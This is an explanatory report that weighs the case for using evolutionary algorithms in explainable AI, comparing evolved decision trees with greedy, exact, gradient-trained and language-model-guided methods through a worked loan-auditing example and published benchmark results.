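# Evolutionary computation for explainable AI: the argument and its limits

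## The three-part argument and the ideas behind it

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, tries to make the decisions of machine learning models understandable to people. Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods modeled on biological evolution. They start with a pool of candidate solutions, alter them at random, keep the better ones and repeat. In recent years, a group of researchers in evolutionary computation has argued that their methods suit XAI unusually well, for three reasons. First, evolutionary algorithms can search directly over models that a person can read, such as decision trees and sets of rules. Second, they need only a model's outputs. Third, they can pursue several goals at once, which matters because a good explanation has to be both true to the model and short enough to follow. Other methods can also do some or all of these things, so the argument depends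 heavily on how evolutionary methods compare with them.

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. The model takes five facts about an applicant (income, existing debt, years in the current job, missed payments and sum requested) and returns "approve" or "decline". An outside auditor has only query access to the model. She can submit applications through a prediction interface and see the decisions, but she gets no probabilities, weights or reasons. The bank's analysts have the model file, but the model combines several hundred decision trees, and none of the analysts can explain in plain words why it declined a particular applicant.

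### How an evolutionary algorithm works

Suppose the auditor wants one small decision tree that gives the same answers as the loan model. She has sent 1,000 old applications through the interface and written down the answer to each. An evolutionary algorithm could then proceed like this:

1. It generates a population of, say, 200 small trees at random. Most are bad. One declines everybody with more than $3,000 of debt, another declines everybody who has held a job for over six years.
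2. It runs the 1,000 applications through every tree and counts how often the tree's answer matches the loan model's. That share is the tree's fitness.
3. It selects parents, favouring the fitter trees. One common way is a small tournament: draw three trees at random and take the best of them.
4. It performs crossover, which means cutting a branch from each of two parents and swapping the branches. A tree with a sensible test on debt may pick up a sensible test on missed payments.
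5. It mutates some of the offspring. An income threshold moves from $30,000 to $34,000, or a test on income becomes a test on years in the job.
6. It puts the offspring in place of the old population, usually keeping the best old tree or two, and goes back to step 2. It stops after a set number of generations, or when fitness no longer rises.

Miikkulainen's teaching slides, *The Basics* (2026), describe the same loop with neural networks as the candidates. The loop hardly changes with the kind of candidate. Researchers call it genetic programming when the candidates are programs, formulas or trees of variable size, and a genetic algorithm when they are strings of ones and zeros. CMA-ES, a popular choice for lists of real numbers, draws each generation from a bell-shaped distribution and then reshapes that distribution based on which draws did well. *EVO-LRP* (2025) applies this kind of search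 to the settings of an existing explanation method that traces a neural network's output back to its inputs.

All three reasons in the argument follow from this loop. The user decides what a candidate looks like, so the candidates can be readable. The algorithm uses only a candidate's fitness score, so it works even if nobody can see inside whatever produced the score. It holds 200 candidates at once, so it can finish with a range of answers.

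The loop also has two weaknesses. First, it does not show how far the best tree found is from the best possible tree, whereas an exact method returns a provably best model within a stated class and size limit. Second, it relies on chance, so it may return different solutions when run again on the same input, as Bacardit, Brownlee and colleagues (2022) point out in *The intersection of Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*. Two runs may give the auditor different trees that match the loan model equally well, one built around debt and the other around missed payments, and she cannot tell from their scores which is the better account of the model.

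### Interpretable models, explanations and black boxes

There are two ways to get a model that people understand. One is to build an interpretable model, whose decisions a person can follow by reading the model itself, as with a small decision tree. The other is to produce a post-hoc explanation, a separate account of an already trained model. Zhou and Hu (2023), in *Evolutionary Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning*, describe a post-hoc explanation as a "model of the model". It has to be both accurate in the areas of interest and understandable itself.

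The auditor's tree is an interpretable model in its own right, but when it is used to explain the bank's decisions, it is also a surrogate. A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the outputs of a more complex one, either for all applicants (a global surrogate) or only for those similar to a particular applicant (a local one). If the tree agrees with the loan model on 940 of the 1,000 applications, its fidelity on that set is 94%. Faithfulness is a harder standard, because the tree must also reflect how the loan model reaches its answers, and high fidelity doesn't guarantee that. If applicants with large debts nearly always have missed payments as well, a tree that tests debt can reproduce the outputs of a model that relies on missed payments.

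Another form of post-hoc explanation is the counterfactual, a changed version of an input for which the model gives a different, specified output. Zhou and Hu give the example of a loan application that the model would have approved if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. The claim is known to be true of the model because someone has run the changed application through it, but it concerns only one applicant and reveals little about the rest of the model's behaviour.

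The survey *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues, 2025) uses the complexity of a problem to distinguish when to explain a complex model from when to replace it with a readable one. It defines a problem's complexity as the complexity of the simplest model that captures it at the accuracy the user wants. If a small tree would predict loan repayment as well as the several hundred trees the bank uses, the bank should switch to the small tree. If no small model is accurate enough, explanation is the only option left. In an intermediate case, a good simple model exists but nobody can find it in practice. The quality of the search matters most there, since a better search could find that model and remove the need for explanation.

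"Black box" has two meanings here. In discussions of AI, it usually means a model too complex for a person to follow, even with full access to it, which is more plainly called an opaque model. In optimisation, it means an objective for which the search can only get a score for each candidate. The search has no formula to use and no gradient to show which small change would improve the score fastest. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the two meanings in a footnote.

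The loan model shows why access and comprehension are separate problems. The bank's analysts can open the model file whenever they like, but they cannot understand the model. The auditor can see only its outputs. If the bank replaced the model with a five-line scorecard, the analysts would understand it at once, but the auditor would still see only outputs. Methods that work from outputs alone solve the auditor's access problem, but they do not by themselves solve the analysts' comprehension problem.

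### Trading one goal against another

The auditor wants her tree to make few errors, meaning few answers that differ from the loan model's, and she wants it small. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and strictly better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates make up the Pareto front. Suppose she has four trees:

- A, with 4% errors and 12 splits
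- B, with 10% errors and 8 splits
- C, with 14% errors and 2 splits
- D, with 12% errors and 9 splits

B dominates D because it has fewer errors and fewer splits. None of A, B and C dominates another, so they form the front, and choosing among them is a matter of preference.

Combining both goals into one score can exclude a tree such as B, which no other tree dominates. Suppose the error percentage has a weight w between 0 and 1, the number of splits has the weight 1 − w, and the tree with the lowest total is chosen. Tree A then scores 12 − 8w, B scores 8 + 2w and C scores 2 + 12w. B beats A only when w is below 0.4 and beats C only when w is above 0.6, so no weight selects B. The same problem occurs in factory scheduling, where *Modeling and optimization of bakery production scheduling to minimize makespan* warns that weights can lead an optimiser to a poor solution when the front has an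 unfavourable shape that nobody knows beforehand.

Another shortcut, which does find B, is to cap the tree at eight splits and search for the fewest errors. Repeating this with other caps produces the whole front, even though the method handles only one goal. Researchers in evolutionary computation also use this approach. In a conference volume edited by Mora and Esparcia-Alcázar (2024), *Evo\* 2023 Late-Breaking Abstracts*, Hurta and colleagues evolve low-power classifiers that detect a side effect of a Parkinson's drug. They set seven caps on energy use, made 100 runs at each, and pooled the results into one front. Over most of the range, this front was better than the one from 700 uncapped runs, and it was worse only at the very highest accuracy. Caps get clumsy as the number of goals grows, but with two goals they are a serious competitor to a multi-objective search.

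### The argument as its authors make it

In the "Why Use EC?" section of a handbook chapter, Zhou and Hu, both at Queen's University in Canada, give three reasons to use evolutionary computation (EC) for explainable AI. First, evolutionary algorithms can work on decision trees, rule systems and other symbolic forms, so they can evolve a readable approximation of all or part of an opaque model. Second, they are flexible because they usually need no derivatives. They still work when an interface returns only predictions, and they can optimise unusual or custom-made measures without the user needing to know much about how to optimise them. For example, the number of splits in a tree has no gradient, but an evolutionary algorithm only has to count the splits. Third, they handle several objectives at once, and explanations need to be both faithful to the model and interpretable to humans. A population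 can also hold deliberately different explanations, which makes it more likely that one of them is useful to somebody.

The ten-author survey, a self-described roadmap, restates all of this. It appeared first as a preprint, *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues, 2024), and then in the October 2025 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation*. The preprint adds that prediction-only interfaces are becoming more common, and that evolutionary methods can still find counterfactuals through them. The chapter and the preprint describe a trade-off between faithfulness and interpretability, while the journal version sets the accuracy of the model against interpretability or the complexity of the explanation. Accuracy is easier to put into a fitness score than faithfulness, because a program can count correct predictions. It can also count how often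 a surrogate agrees with a model, but neither count measures faithfulness in the strict sense.

The 2023 chapter says that evolving symbolic or interpretable models can "guarantee interpretability of the evolved representation". The 2024 preprint keeps "guarantee", and the 2025 journal text uses "ensure", which is barely weaker.

Either word is too strong, because the roadmap places interpretability on a spectrum and says that it depends on the reader's knowledge and experience and decreases as a model grows. The preprint lists a genetic program with many instructions as an example of something that is hard to understand because of its size. Similarly, every part of a tree with 400 splits is readable, but nobody can read the tree as a whole. The choice of components guarantees only that each piece makes sense by itself. Keeping the whole model short requires a size limit or a fitness score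 that takes size into account.

Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023) are more careful in their survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence by Genetic Programming*, writing that evolved models "tend to be more interpretable" than standard ones such as neural networks. They add that genetic programming researchers did not explicitly consider interpretability until recently, which means that any improvement in much of the older work they review was a by-product.

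Most of the people who make this case work in evolutionary computation. Bacardit and colleagues wrote their position paper for the first workshop on the subject, held in July 2022 at the Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference (GECCO). The workshop has run every year since, and six of the roadmap's authors organised the fifth, at GECCO 2026. An older workshop on evolved rules, which held its 29th edition at the same conference, also presents interpretability as a selling point in GECCO's *Call for Papers*. Outside GECCO, a 2026 workshop described in IEEE WCCI's *Bridging Evolutionary Optimization and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* proposed treating explainability as a measurable objective within the search. EvoStar, the main European event in the field, has planned a special session for its 2027 conference. The session's organisers, based in Mexico and Portugal, call evolutionary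 computation "particularly well suited" to such problems in EvoStar's *Evolutionary Computation for Explainable and Trustworthy AI*.

Bacardit and colleagues say openly that they want more people outside their field to use its tools. That is a good reason to check carefully which competing methods the supporting experiments include, without dismissing the argument.

### Can, or does it better?

Each part of the argument has a weak form, that an evolutionary algorithm can do a task, and a strong form, that it does so better than the alternatives. Supporters move between the two, and "well suited" could mean either. Bacardit and colleagues come closest to asking outright for the strong form, because they want applications in which evolution is "not just a replaceable alternative" to another search method.

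| Part of the argument | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Readable models | An evolutionary algorithm can find trees, rules or formulas that a person can follow | At the same size, it finds more accurate ones than other learners do |
| Outputs only | It can produce explanations with query access alone | For the same number of queries, its explanations are better than those of other methods that need only outputs |
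| Several goals | One run can return a range of trade-offs | That range is better than what repeated single-goal runs give for the same effort |

For readable models, a few evolved trees are nearly enough to establish the weak form, but somebody should also check that people can follow them. Researchers usually count splits or rules instead, which is easy but only a proxy for how well people understand a tree. A better test would give people the tree and a new applicant's details and ask them to predict the tree's output.

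Testing the strong form requires comparing methods on the same data, at the same model size, with similar effort spent on tuning each one. Bacardit and colleagues give a reason to expect evolution to do better: most traditional tree learners are greedy, fixing one split at a time, while evolution searches over whole models. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because exact methods also search over whole models and prove that their result is optimal. Beating greedy learners is therefore not enough to prove the strong form where an exact method can finish in reasonable time.

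The weak form of the outputs-only claim hardly needs an experiment, because the loop uses only fitness values, and the auditor can compute those from "approve" and "decline". But evolution is one branch of the large family of derivative-free search methods, and many of the others need only the same information. The crudest tries random changes to an application and keeps the best. Useful evidence would therefore compare evolution with other methods, including at least random search, at an equal number of queries. The bank's analysts have more methods to compare, since they can also use ones that look inside the model. An evolutionary algorithm may still be a reasonable choice for them, because the output of several hundred combined trees changes in steps, which gives a gradient method little useful information.

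A single run that returns trees like A, B and C demonstrates the weak form of the argument about several goals. To support the strong form, that run has to beat the method of caps using the same total amount of computation. Evidence that somebody wants the whole range of trees would also help, since an auditor who must file one tree with her report gets less from a front of thirty than a researcher comparing explanations does.

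### The authors' own caveat

Zhou and Hu and the roadmap both put scalability first among the difficulties. Methods that work well on small models and datasets may need too much computation on large ones, but the large models are the opaque ones that most need explaining.

A population of 200 evolved over 100 generations requires 20,000 fitness evaluations. This is manageable for the auditor because she has the loan model's answers on file and only has to run her own small trees. The evaluations become much more demanding when every candidate is a new application that has to go through the bank's interface.

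Zhou and Hu write that as a model grows, a global surrogate either becomes a poor approximation or grows too large for people to interpret. More computing power would not solve this problem. They suggest explaining single decisions, or particular properties and components of the model, instead. That seems sensible, but it gives up the most attractive part of the claim about readable models, that one short tree could stand in for the whole opaque model.

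Stegherr, Heider and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint from inside the field in *Performance and Explainability Requirements of Evolutionary Algorithms in Real-World Physics-Informed Optimization*. They write that research on evolutionary computation often concentrates on smaller, simplified problems, and that practitioners in many areas do not seriously consider the methods as a result. They are writing about physics-based modelling, but the concern also applies to evolved decision trees. A good tree evolved from 1,000 loan applications with five facts each is weak evidence that the method would work for a lender with ten million applications and 500 facts about each.

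## Evolving a decision tree from data

The bank could replace its loan model with a small decision tree if the tree predicted repayment about as well. To find out, its analysts would search for the best small tree using records of past loans, each marked "repaid" or "defaulted". Evolution is one way to search, but it competes with greedy learners, which finish in a fraction of a second, and exact methods, which can prove that no better tree of the same size exists.

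### How genetic programming handles a tree

Subtree crossover, a popular form of crossover for trees, swaps a randomly chosen branch of one parent with a randomly chosen branch of the other. Suppose one parent tests debt at the root and then tests missed payments if debt is high. The other tests income at the root and then tests the sum requested if income is low. If crossover swaps the branches that hold the second tests, one child tests debt and then the sum requested, and the other tests income and then missed payments.

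Besides moving a threshold or changing the fact in a split, mutation can replace a whole branch with a new random one. The effect of a change depends on where in the tree it occurs. Moving the debt threshold at the root from $3,000 to $30,000 sends a large share of applicants down a different branch, while the same change just above a leaf may affect only a few. In *Decision Tree Induction Through LLMs via Semantically-Aware Evolution*, Liu, Huynh and van der Schaar (2025) see this as a weakness of ordinary genetic programming, because a small change to a tree's structure can badly disrupt its predictions and the standard operators make changes without taking that into account.

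Crossover can also make trees deeper. If it moves a three-level branch to the bottom of a four-level tree, the child may have seven levels. Most systems therefore set a depth limit and reject or trim any child that exceeds it. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves and 2^d − 1 splits, so limits of three, four and five allow up to 7, 15 and 31 splits respectively.

Without a limit, evolved trees tend to keep growing long after their fitness has stopped improving, a problem called bloat. The usual explanation is that some splits do nothing. If a branch contains only applicants with debt above $5,000, a second test for debt above $3,000 sends them all the same way, and the branch that nobody reaches can contain anything. A split is also useless if both of its leaves give the same answer. Liu and colleagues print a credit-risk tree that tests whether the applicant has a telephone, then predicts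 the same class either way. Useless splits don't reduce accuracy, and they even give a tree some protection. A crossover that lands in an unreachable branch leaves the predictions unchanged, so bulky trees have more children that are as fit as they are.

A depth limit contains bloat but doesn't remove it, since some of the 15 permitted splits may still be dead. Another remedy is parsimony pressure, which subtracts a penalty for size from the fitness score. Marton's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, lists it among the attractions of evolved trees. If fitness is accuracy minus 0.002 for every split, a split on 1,000 records has to correct more than two of them to raise fitness. The analysts could also treat size as a separate goal and keep the whole Pareto front, or delete the dead branches at the end.

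### Where a greedy learner gets no signal

The standard greedy learner is CART, short for "classification and regression trees", which dates from 1984. It finds the single split that best separates the classes, fixes that split for good, and repeats the process within each of the two resulting groups. To compare splits, it usually uses Gini impurity. If a share p of the loans in a group was repaid, the group's impurity is

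G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

The impurity of a group is the chance that two loans drawn at random from it, with replacement, had different outcomes. It is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mix. The gain from a split is the group's impurity minus the average impurity of the two parts, weighted by their sizes.

Now take 100 made-up loans on which the outcome depends on two facts jointly, a pattern known as XOR, or "exclusive or":

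| | Small sum | Large sum |
|---|---|---|
| Short time in job | 25 repaid | 25 defaulted |
| Long time in job | 25 defaulted | 25 repaid |

Half of the 100 loans were repaid, so the impurity at the root is 0.5. Splitting on time in the job gives two groups of 50, each with 25 repaid loans and an impurity of 0.5. The gain is 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0. Splitting on the sum also gains nothing. Yet a tree that tests one of these facts and then the other classifies every loan correctly.

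A greedy learner that requires a positive gain stops at the root and gets half the loans wrong. One that splits anyway will work if these are the only two facts, but an irrelevant third fact can mislead it. Suppose half the applications arrived in the morning, and by chance 28 of those 50 loans were repaid, against 22 of the 50 from the afternoon. Each group then has an impurity of 0.4928, so splitting on time of day gains 0.0072. Splitting on either relevant fact gains zero, so time of day becomes the root. With a depth limit of two, each path can then test only one of the two relevant facts.

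Real data is rarely so symmetrical, but milder versions occur. Marton works through 20 passengers from a simplified Titanic dataset, using only age and fare category. At the root, the best split on age has a gain of 0.080 and fare has a gain of 0.000 to three decimals, so CART starts with age. Its finished tree has four splits and classifies 85% of the passengers correctly. A tree from a genetic algorithm puts fare at the root and reaches 95% with five splits. Both trees were scored on the same 20 passengers they were fitted to, so the example illustrates how the search methods differ but doesn't show which tree would predict better for other passengers.

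An obvious fix is to look one step ahead before choosing each split. This solves XOR and reaches 90% on the Titanic passengers. But the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps, and Marton cites experiments in which lookahead rarely helped much and sometimes produced worse trees than plain greedy learning.

Evolution avoids the problem because it scores whole trees. Suppose each loan is described by five yes-or-no facts, and every candidate tree splits once at the root and once more on each side, with each leaf predicting the majority outcome. A tree that splits on time in the job at the root and on the sum on only one side gets 75% of the loans right, so selection can favour it over less accurate trees. About 1.6% of random trees of this shape are perfect, so a starting population of 200 should contain about three.

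With 50 facts, however, only two in 125,000 random trees are perfect, and only about one starting population in four contains a tree that scores 75%. Until one appears, nearly every candidate scores about 50%, so selection has almost no effect. Marton argues more generally that extra features barely affect the running time of an evolutionary algorithm but make it harder to find a good split by random mutation.

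Then again, 125,000 trees is not many. A computer can simply try them all.

### How exact methods search every tree

The program doesn't have to try all 125,000 combinations of splits. Once the root has divided the loans into two groups, the best split for one group doesn't depend on the best split for the other. So for each of the 50 possible roots, the program can test 50 splits on the left and 50 on the right separately, which takes 5,000 checks.

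The same idea works for deeper trees. Let E(D, d) be the fewest errors that any tree of depth at most d can make on a group of records D. A tree of depth 0 is a single leaf, and its errors are the records outside the majority class. For larger depths,

E(D, d) = the smaller of E(D, 0) and the minimum over all facts f of [E(D with f, d − 1) + E(D without f, d − 1)]

Dynamic programming solves each of these smaller problems once and stores the answer. Testing for a long time in the job and then for a large sum leads to the same group of loans as testing in the opposite order, so the program can reuse the stored answer. Branch and bound then skips candidates that cannot beat the best tree found so far. If that tree makes 40 errors and the left side of a new candidate makes at least 25, the right side must make 14 or fewer for the candidate to be better. As soon as the program can show that this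 is impossible, it drops the candidate. The final tree is still provably the best, because the program skips only candidates that it has shown to be no better.

*Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) traces this line of work to DL8 (2007) and its successor DL8.5 (2020), which added branch and bound. Finding an optimal tree is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. With dynamic programming, the worst-case running time grows linearly with the number of records but exponentially with the size of the tree and the number of yes-or-no features.

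The practical limits are higher than that suggests. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) found that depth-four trees were feasible for about 250 yes-or-no features with 100,000 records, or 150 features with a million records. Most exact methods first turn a numeric fact such as income into several of these features ("is income above $30,000?"), so 25 numeric facts with ten thresholds each produce 250 features.

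*Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) removes this step and searches all the thresholds directly. This takes longer, and when van der Linden and colleagues ran the method on 109 datasets with a 24-hour limit, it did not finish on 17.

*Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* points out that the usual dynamic programming methods for exact search, if stopped early, may leave a lopsided tree that is worse than a greedy one. An evolutionary algorithm can return the best tree it has found so far whenever it is stopped. Newer exact methods are meant to do the same, including *Literati* (2026), which also describes SPLIT, a compromise that gives up the guarantee of an optimal tree and finishes part of the tree greedily.

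### Exact against greedy on 109 datasets

A tree that is provably best on past loans may still do badly on new ones. Critics have long suspected that exact methods overfit, meaning they learn chance patterns in the training data, and earlier comparisons with CART gave conflicting results. Van der Linden and colleagues reviewed these comparisons and found that most of the conflict came from how the studies were set up. Only some held CART to the same depth limit as the exact method, and many did not tune the size of the exact trees.

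They tuned both methods and compared them on 109 public datasets, each with two classes and at most 50 features. At the same depth limit, the exact trees were more accurate than CART's on unseen data, by 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. CART without a depth limit did marginally better than the exact trees of depth five, but its trees were about five times larger. The comparison at equal size is the relevant one for the analysts, who want a tree short enough to read.

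CART still produced larger trees than the exact method when given more data. On artificial data generated by a tree with eight leaves, both methods eventually predicted perfectly, but CART needed 11 leaves. With 10,000 training examples from an electricity market, the two methods were about equally accurate, but the exact tree had eight leaves and CART's had over a hundred.

The advantage is less certain when both methods use the original numbers instead of yes-or-no questions. On the 92 datasets that the exact method could finish, the average differences were 1.2 points at depth three and 1.4 points at depth four, and neither was statistically significant.

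The exact trees did best when they were optimised for accuracy itself, and significantly worse when they were optimised for Gini impurity. Greedy learners need a stand-in like Gini because many different splits leave accuracy unchanged, so accuracy is often no help in choosing between them. Advocates of evolution rightly say that their methods can optimise the real goal directly, but exact methods can do so too.

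### LLEGO: a language model proposes the offspring

The study by Liu and colleagues is the most direct test of evolution against both competing approaches. Their system, LLEGO, uses genetic programming in which a large language model performs crossover and mutation. LLEGO represents each tree as text so the model can read the feature names and thresholds.

For crossover, LLEGO draws four parents, favouring the fitter ones, and puts them in a prompt with their scores and a description of the data. It then asks for a new tree whose fitness is the best parent's score plus a tenth of the gap between the best and worst scores. In one printed example on credit risk, the parents score 0.5882, 0.5930, 0.6162 and 0.6815, so the target is 0.6908. For mutation, LLEGO draws the parents at random, leaves out their scores and asks for something different. It then favours suggestions to which the model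 gave a low probability, since these tend to differ most from the parents.

The population has 25 trees and evolves for 25 generations. It starts from CART trees, each fitted to a quarter of the training data. Every generation adds 25 offspring from crossover and 25 from mutation, and the best 25 distinct trees survive. At the end, LLEGO returns the tree that does best on a separate validation set.

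Liu and colleagues tested it on 12 public datasets, seven for classification and five for regression (predicting a number), with five random seeds and ten minutes per run, including tuning. On classification, they compared it with two greedy learners (CART and C4.5), two exact methods (DL8.5 and GOSDT) and GATree, a conventional evolutionary program. They scored each tree by balanced accuracy, which is the share of each class that the tree labels correctly, averaged over the classes. The ranks in the table below are theirs, and the last column is this report's average of the scores they give for the seven classification datasets.

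| Method | Type | Mean rank, depth 3 | Mean rank, depth 4 | Average balanced accuracy, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLEGO | Evolution with a language model | 1.6 | 1.0 | 76.8% |
| CART | Greedy | 2.9 | 2.9 | 75.1% |
| GOSDT | Exact | 4.4 | 4.3 | 74.0% |
| C4.5 | Greedy | 4.9 | 3.6 | 73.5% |
| GATree | Conventional evolution | 4.3 | 4.6 | 73.3% |
| DL8.5 | Exact | 3.0 | 4.7 | 71.6% |

A mean rank of 1.0 means that LLEGO came first on all seven datasets, but the margins were often small. Its lead over CART averaged 1.7 points, with 0.3 on one dataset and 4.4 on another. On most datasets, the scores varied by a point or more between seeds.

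GATree, which uses conventional evolution, scored below CART on six of the seven datasets at depth four, even though its population also started from CART trees. With 19,200 tree evaluations instead of 620, it matched CART on average, but it took 773 seconds, while CART takes a fraction of a second.

### Did the exact methods get a fair test?

The exact methods' poor showing conflicts with the results on 109 datasets, and there are several likely reasons.

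LLEGO selected trees by balanced accuracy, the measure used for the ranking, but nothing in the settings that Liu and colleagues list suggests that DL8.5 or GOSDT did the same. The difference matters when classes are uneven, as in the credit data, where about 71% of people are good risks. A tree that calls everybody a good risk has a plain accuracy of 71% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, while a tree that gets 70% of each class right scores 70% on both. An exact method that maximises plain accuracy would have to choose the first tree, even though it doesn't separate good risks from bad. DL8.5 scored 57.6% on the credit data at depth four, as one would expect if it had maximised plain accuracy.

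Matching the objectives would probably have helped the exact methods, but not by a lot. When van der Linden and colleagues optimised both exact trees and CART for balanced accuracy, the exact trees were significantly better only at depth three. At depth four, their average lead of 0.8 points was not significant, and at depth five CART had the better average rank.

Tuning is another likely reason. GOSDT applies a penalty for every leaf, and Liu and colleagues gave their tuning program ten tries to choose a penalty between 0.001 and 1. Van der Linden and colleagues cap it at 0.05. With two classes, a penalty of 0.5 or more rules out any split, because a split must cut the error rate by more than the penalty and a single leaf is wrong at most half the time. Unless the ten tries were concentrated at low values, many of them would have produced a single leaf. On one dataset GOSDT has the same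 score at depths three and four, which also hints that its trees were too small to use the extra level.

DL8.5 has the opposite problem. Its average score fell by more than a point when it was allowed an extra level, and it had the largest gap between training and test performance of all six methods. Liu and colleagues trained on 20% of each dataset, which for the 270 heart patients means 54 people. They chose such small training sets to bring out the differences between the methods, and they write that the methods perform comparably when there is enough data. This is a legitimate test, since hospitals often have no more data than that, but small training sets also give the biggest advantage to a system with prior knowledge and make an exact search most likely to fit noise.

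LLEGO does bring prior knowledge, because its language model was trained on text that links high blood pressure to heart disease. Liu and colleagues reran it on five of the datasets with all names and descriptions removed, leaving only features called X_1, X_2 and so on. They call the results similar, which is fair at depth three. At depth four, however, LLEGO lost an average of two points and scored lower on all five datasets, which left it about level with CART (67.9% against 67.7%). Most of its advantage over CART at that depth therefore seems to come from the names and descriptions.

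The model may also have seen these well-known public datasets during its training. Two private medical datasets give a cleaner test. LLEGO beat CART on both, by 1.3 and 1.6 points, but it beat GATree by 0.4 points on each, well within the variation between seeds.

LLEGO used a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which is now very old. A rerun with GPT-4 on three seeds raised the score on four datasets, left two unchanged and lowered one, for an average gain of about 0.3 points. A current model might do much better, especially when the features have meaningful names, so the published figures are a poor guide to what such systems can do today. LLEGO also took about 430 seconds per run at depth four, compared with 16 for GATree. Calls to the model took up most of that time, which newer systems could reduce.

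The study shows that a language model can make evolution much better at finding small trees when data is scarce, but not that evolution beats a well-tuned exact method. Van der Linden and colleagues leave evolutionary methods to future work, so they can't settle that question either.

### Training a tree by gradient descent

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which nudges all of a model's numbers at once in the direction that reduces the error. An ordinary tree seems unsuited to this because it tests one fact at each split and sends each applicant either left or right. A tiny change to a threshold usually changes nothing, but occasionally it moves an applicant to another leaf.

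*GradTree* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) gets around this with a straight-through operator. Each split holds a weight and a threshold for every feature. To make a prediction, the tree rounds these to one feature and a hard left-or-right decision. When the algorithm computes the gradient to improve the tree, it skips the rounding and treats the choices as smooth. All the splits adjust together, so the choice at the root can still change during training. The finished tree is a normal one, with one test per split.

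Marton and colleagues report that GradTree outperforms existing methods on two-class problems and is competitive when there are more classes. Van der Linden and colleagues object that the comparison limited DL8.5 to depth four and did not tune it, while most of the other trees had seven to ten levels. This is a good reason to doubt DL8.5's low ranking. But the evolutionary method came last on both kinds of problem, below even the restricted DL8.5.

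GradTree is thus a second alternative to evolution that adjusts whole trees, and it fits easily into systems that already train by gradient descent. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best tree, and GradTree also needs a goal with a usable gradient, which evolution does not.

### Listing every good tree

A population can hold many different trees that are about equally good. The analysts may want that choice, for instance if the bank's lawyers object to one tree. Exact methods used to return only one tree, which gave evolution a clear advantage.

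A Rashomon set is the set of all models that score close to the best one. It is named after the film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Suppose a decision tree's score is its error rate plus a small penalty for each leaf, so that lower is better. If the best tree scores 0.20 and the tolerance is 5%, the set contains every tree that scores 0.21 or less. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced a way to find the full set for small trees.

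With ten features and a depth of four, these sets may contain more than a trillion trees, according to Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*. Their program, SORTD, therefore produces the trees from best to worst, and the user can stop at any time. SORTD again relies on the two sides of a split being independent. If the best left branch and the best right branch each add 0.10 to the score, the best tree with that root scores 0.20. The second-best tree must use either the second-best left branch or the second-best right one. If those add 0.40 and 0.32, the two candidates score 0.50 and 0.42, so SORTD produces the 0.42 tree next and keeps the other in the queue. SORTD was up to 100 times faster than the earlier method.

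With the complete list, the analysts can look for the tree that treats two groups of applicants most equally, or for one that doesn't use age. A population from an evolutionary algorithm offers a similar choice, but it is a sample, and nobody knows which trees are missing. If every tree in the complete list uses age, the analysts know that every tree within the depth limit and within 5% of the best score does too.

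The method finds fair trees only among those that score close to the best. It misses a tree that is much fairer but scores 10% worse, whereas a multi-objective search could include it.

### What evolution still adds

Flexible goals are the strongest candidate. Liu and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a well-known dataset on reoffending, by changing only LLEGO's fitness score. They added a fairness term that measures the gap between racial groups in how often the tree correctly identifies members of the class it is meant to detect. The gap fell from 0.308 to 0.161, while balanced accuracy fell only from 65.2% to 65.1%. But van der Linden and colleagues note that exact methods can also handle fairness limits and weight different errors unequally. Rashomon sets also cover some of the goals that are hard to optimise directly.

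Liu and colleagues also write that exact methods apply only to classification, so they didn't compare against one on their five regression datasets. That claim was already out of date. SORTD handles regression trees, *RS-ORT* (2025) presents a branch-and-bound method for them, and van der Linden and colleagues cite an exact method from 2024. It's a pity that the comparison included none of these, because regression gave conventional evolution its best result, and an exact tree would have shown how much room for improvement remained. On a dataset of car prices at depth four, GATree's squared error was 0.100 and CART's was 0.269.

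Unusual kinds of split are another candidate. *Interpretable Rule Discovery Through Bilevel Optimization of Split-Rules of Nonlinear Decision Trees* (Dhebar and Deb, 2020) uses a genetic algorithm to find splits that are short formulas, with up to three terms in which features are multiplied together or raised to small powers. One level of the search chooses the form of the formula and another sets its coefficients. Such a split can solve XOR at the root, because the product of the two facts separates the classes perfectly when both are coded as −1 or +1. The tree still grows greedily from the top, so evolution has a narrower role here than in GATree or LLEGO.

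On a breast cancer dataset, a single evolved split reached 96.5% accuracy, while CART reached 94.3% with almost 12 splits. On data from a car manufacturer, CART was more accurate, at 91.1% against 89.9%, but it used about 30 splits while the evolved trees used two. However, features appeared 18 times in those two splits, some of them raised to powers, so it isn't obvious that people would find them easier to read than 30 simple thresholds.

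Exact methods are starting to handle more complicated splits too. *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025) presents the first exact algorithm for trees whose splits are curved surfaces, and *Literati* covers trees whose splits can follow a more complicated pattern along a feature than a single threshold. Such splits create many more possibilities to check, so evolution is likely to keep an advantage in scale for some time.

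The exact method should be the default for the bank's analysts, who have a few dozen features, a limit of four levels and a goal such as accuracy. Most of the evidence suggests it is at least as good as CART at that size, and it comes with a proof that the search missed no better tree. Evolution offers no such proof, and in its conventional form it often does worse than CART. The case for evolution is stronger with more features, deeper trees or unusual splits, where exact methods run out of time. Even then, a language model that uses the meanings of the features may matter more than the evolutionary loop around it.

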